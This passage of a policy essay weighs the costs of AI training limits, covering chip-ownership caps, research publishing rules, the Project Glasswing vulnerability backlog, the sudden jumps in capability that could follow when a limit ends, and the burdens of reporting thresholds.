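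Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse some of the powers in MIRI's draft agreement, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Anyone who expects this to happen soon may accept a lot of monitoring to prevent it, but someone who mainly wants to stop fraud and hacking would gain much less from the same loss of privacy.

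### How many chips a person could own

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI accept that the controls they advocate would make it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They say something would be lost, but they think a cap set too high would kill everyone, while one set too low would only delay some interesting projects. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the rule at first. MIRI's draft sets the cap at 16, though Scher and colleagues say it might have to come down to eight.

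It would probably have to fall much further if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks threefold a year too. Starting from 16 H100s, the cap would reach n H100s after

t = ln(16/n) / ln(a)

years, where a is the yearly improvement in methods. The RTX 5090, the gaming card that can run small models close to the frontier, has about a fifth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so n is 0.2 for one card.

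| Yearly improvement in methods | Time until the cap is one H100 | Time until it is one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 6.8 years | 10.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |

Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary people's computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research instead. Under their plan, people could keep their computers unmonitored only if governments stopped researchers from publishing, or even finding, much better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could learn something about how intelligence works just by studying existing models, so a ban on new ones would not end the problem.

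Plan A would not restrict today's phones and laptops. If the world's stock of consumer computing power roughly doubled, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might tax further production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Manufacturers would bear most of the burden, and nobody would need a licence to own a laptop. But if algorithms improved, fewer phones and computers could train a frontier model, and governments would have to act sooner.

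### Who would decide what is allowed

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training run in any member country that cost more than about $19,000. Other countries could join the council that runs the agreement only if both governments agreed. Companies that were already ahead would also benefit, since they would keep the strongest existing models and nobody could legally train a better one. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warns that too much regulation could centralise power and let some people's values prevail over others'.

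The AI Futures Project thinks the AI race is more likely to concentrate power than limits are. If one company wins, a few people might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Plan A would instead cap AI capabilities for everyone and raise the cap slowly. Smaller countries would get a share of the chips in return for joining, and companies would have to publish their methods.

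*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) says the publishing rule would be radical. Roughly speaking, the public could see anything that a company's own researchers could see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The finished weights would stay secret, but any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader.

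Governments might adopt only the restrictive half of this plan. Alexander worries that they would ban new open-weight models, which he considers a real loss of freedom, without ever making companies publish their methods. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expects this, arguing that every plan that spreads power has a similar alternative that leaves it with the people in charge, who will prefer the alternative. The plan's writer had already answered that governments could turn any of the proposed plans in an authoritarian direction, which is true but gives no reason to think the publishing rule would survive negotiations. When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used a power to restrict and did not make any company's methods public.

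The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout at each other and bargain until both agree to a ban. Without a set procedure, two leaders would largely decide what everyone else could develop. The AI Futures Project debated how much structure to include and says it would welcome a better design.

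Publishing methods would also weaken a limit's effect on small groups, because they could copy any method that didn't need many chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted secrecy instead, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for sharing advanced results. A member of the project's team replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would keep new methods away from criminals, but would also leave citizens less able to check what companies and governments were doing.

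### Whether defenders need better models

Better methods also make the largest developers' models more capable (the performance effect), so these developers usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the developers could use this lead to protect everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them. A training limit would stop defenders from getting stronger models, while attackers could keep the open models they already had.

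How much defenders would lose depends on the level of the limit. A cap as high as Aguirre's would leave developers of open models free to catch up with the leaders. In July 2026 they were only four to seven months behind on hacking, so defenders' lead could disappear within a year under such a cap. MIRI's much lower ceiling would stop the open developers too, so defenders would keep roughly the lead they had when the agreement began.

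Project Glasswing is the best evidence so far of what defenders do with a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The company argued that defenders had to act immediately because AI would improve greatly within months. By 22 May, about 50 partners had helped to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

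By then, people were finding flaws faster than they could check, report and fix them. Some open-source developers couldn't keep up and asked Anthropic to slow down, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures.

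The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger five months after the launch. The ledger contained only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings Anthropic said it had made. It listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported to the software's maintainers without a confirmed fix.

These figures may understate how quickly defenders worked, because some findings will turn out not to be real flaws and the ledger may miss some repairs. Companies fixing their own code seem to have done much better. HotHardware reports that business customers using another Anthropic tool patched 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar hacking abilities about five months after Anthropic announced its model, when most of the flaws in the ledger were still unrepaired.

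In software security, then, defenders could probably do more with extra time than with a stronger model. They already have thousands of known flaws to repair and models that can help. A limit that delayed the next generation of attackers' tools might help defenders on balance. It could instead hurt them if stronger models would be good enough at writing and testing repairs to clear the backlog. Anthropic plans to give more defenders access to such models and hopes this will give them a "permanent advantage".

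Some people would rather adapt to new capabilities than limit training. Each time a large developer discovered a dangerous capability, governments and companies would use the months before it spread to prepare. To defend against hacking, they could patch software. To defend against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order could check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Many already do, and the check works whichever AI model the customer has used. But a customer refused by one company can try another, so the protection depends on nearly all suppliers taking part.

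Adapting in time is harder in biology. A software company can send out a patch in a day, while a new vaccine has to go through trials before factories make it and clinics give it to millions of people. Pilz and colleagues accept that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even much better models would not protect defenders. Scher and colleagues go further and think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. This is a strong argument for delaying models that could help make biological weapons, but a much weaker one for fraud and routine hacking, where ordinary precautions already prevent most of the harm.

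### What could happen when a limit ends

Chipmakers could keep making chips during a training limit, and researchers could keep having ideas. If the limit then collapsed, developers could use everything that had accumulated at once. After T years, the largest possible run would exceed the largest one before the limit, in effective compute, by a factor of

(c × a)ᵀ

Here c is the yearly growth in the stock of chips and a is again the yearly improvement in methods. This assumes that the largest run would use the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time. Recently, frontier compute has grown fivefold a year and methods have improved threefold a year, a combined gain of fifteenfold a year. The last column below shows how long the same gain would take at that pace.

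| What grows during a five-year limit | Possible jump | Equivalent past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 2.5-fold a year, methods 3-fold | 24,000 times | 3.7 years |
| Chips 2.5-fold a year, methods 1.5-fold | 740 times | 2.4 years |
| Methods only, 1.5-fold a year | 8 times | 9 months |

Developers would still be behind where they would have been without the limit, but a single training run could produce years of progress. If someone published a similar model a few months later, small groups would get several years of new capabilities at once, and defenders would have only those few months to prepare for them.

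The size of the jump depends on what else governments restrict. MIRI's draft would slow progress in methods by restricting research, and the council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest expansion. The council would also have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, to prevent a country from joining the agreement, building up a chip industry and then leaving.

Scher and colleagues considered the stricter option of dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They chose instead to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, but this means a government that withdrew could start a large training run almost immediately.

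Plan A would keep adding chips throughout the agreement. In case the agreement collapses, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New American data centres would go in Mongolia, close to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, close to the United States. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. One of Plan A's writers estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that such an agreement would collapse or badly weaken within ten years.

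The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either government would accept this. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. There would also be no clear warning sign. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

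### The costs of reporting thresholds

Laws that only require reports avoid most of these drawbacks. The thresholds for powerful models in Europe and California rely on developers' own figures, and reaching them costs about $19 million or more. These laws don't cap how many chips a person may own or require inspection of customers' traffic. The surveillance objection would be stronger if governments began inspecting chips to verify the reports.

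Concentration of power is a smaller problem under these laws, but large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, and officials who can block a model from the market could favour some companies over others. If the European Union left its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold unchanged as algorithms improved, increasingly capable models would escape the duties. If it divided the threshold by three each year to keep pace, after three years the duties would apply to runs costing about $700,000, and many small companies would have to comply.

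The objections about defenders and sudden progress hardly apply to a reporting threshold, because developers could go on training. Pilz and colleagues expect reports to help defenders, since governments that learn of a dangerous capability early can start to prepare before it spreads. But the threshold would not delay the spread, so defenders would have to prepare much faster than they did during Project Glasswing.
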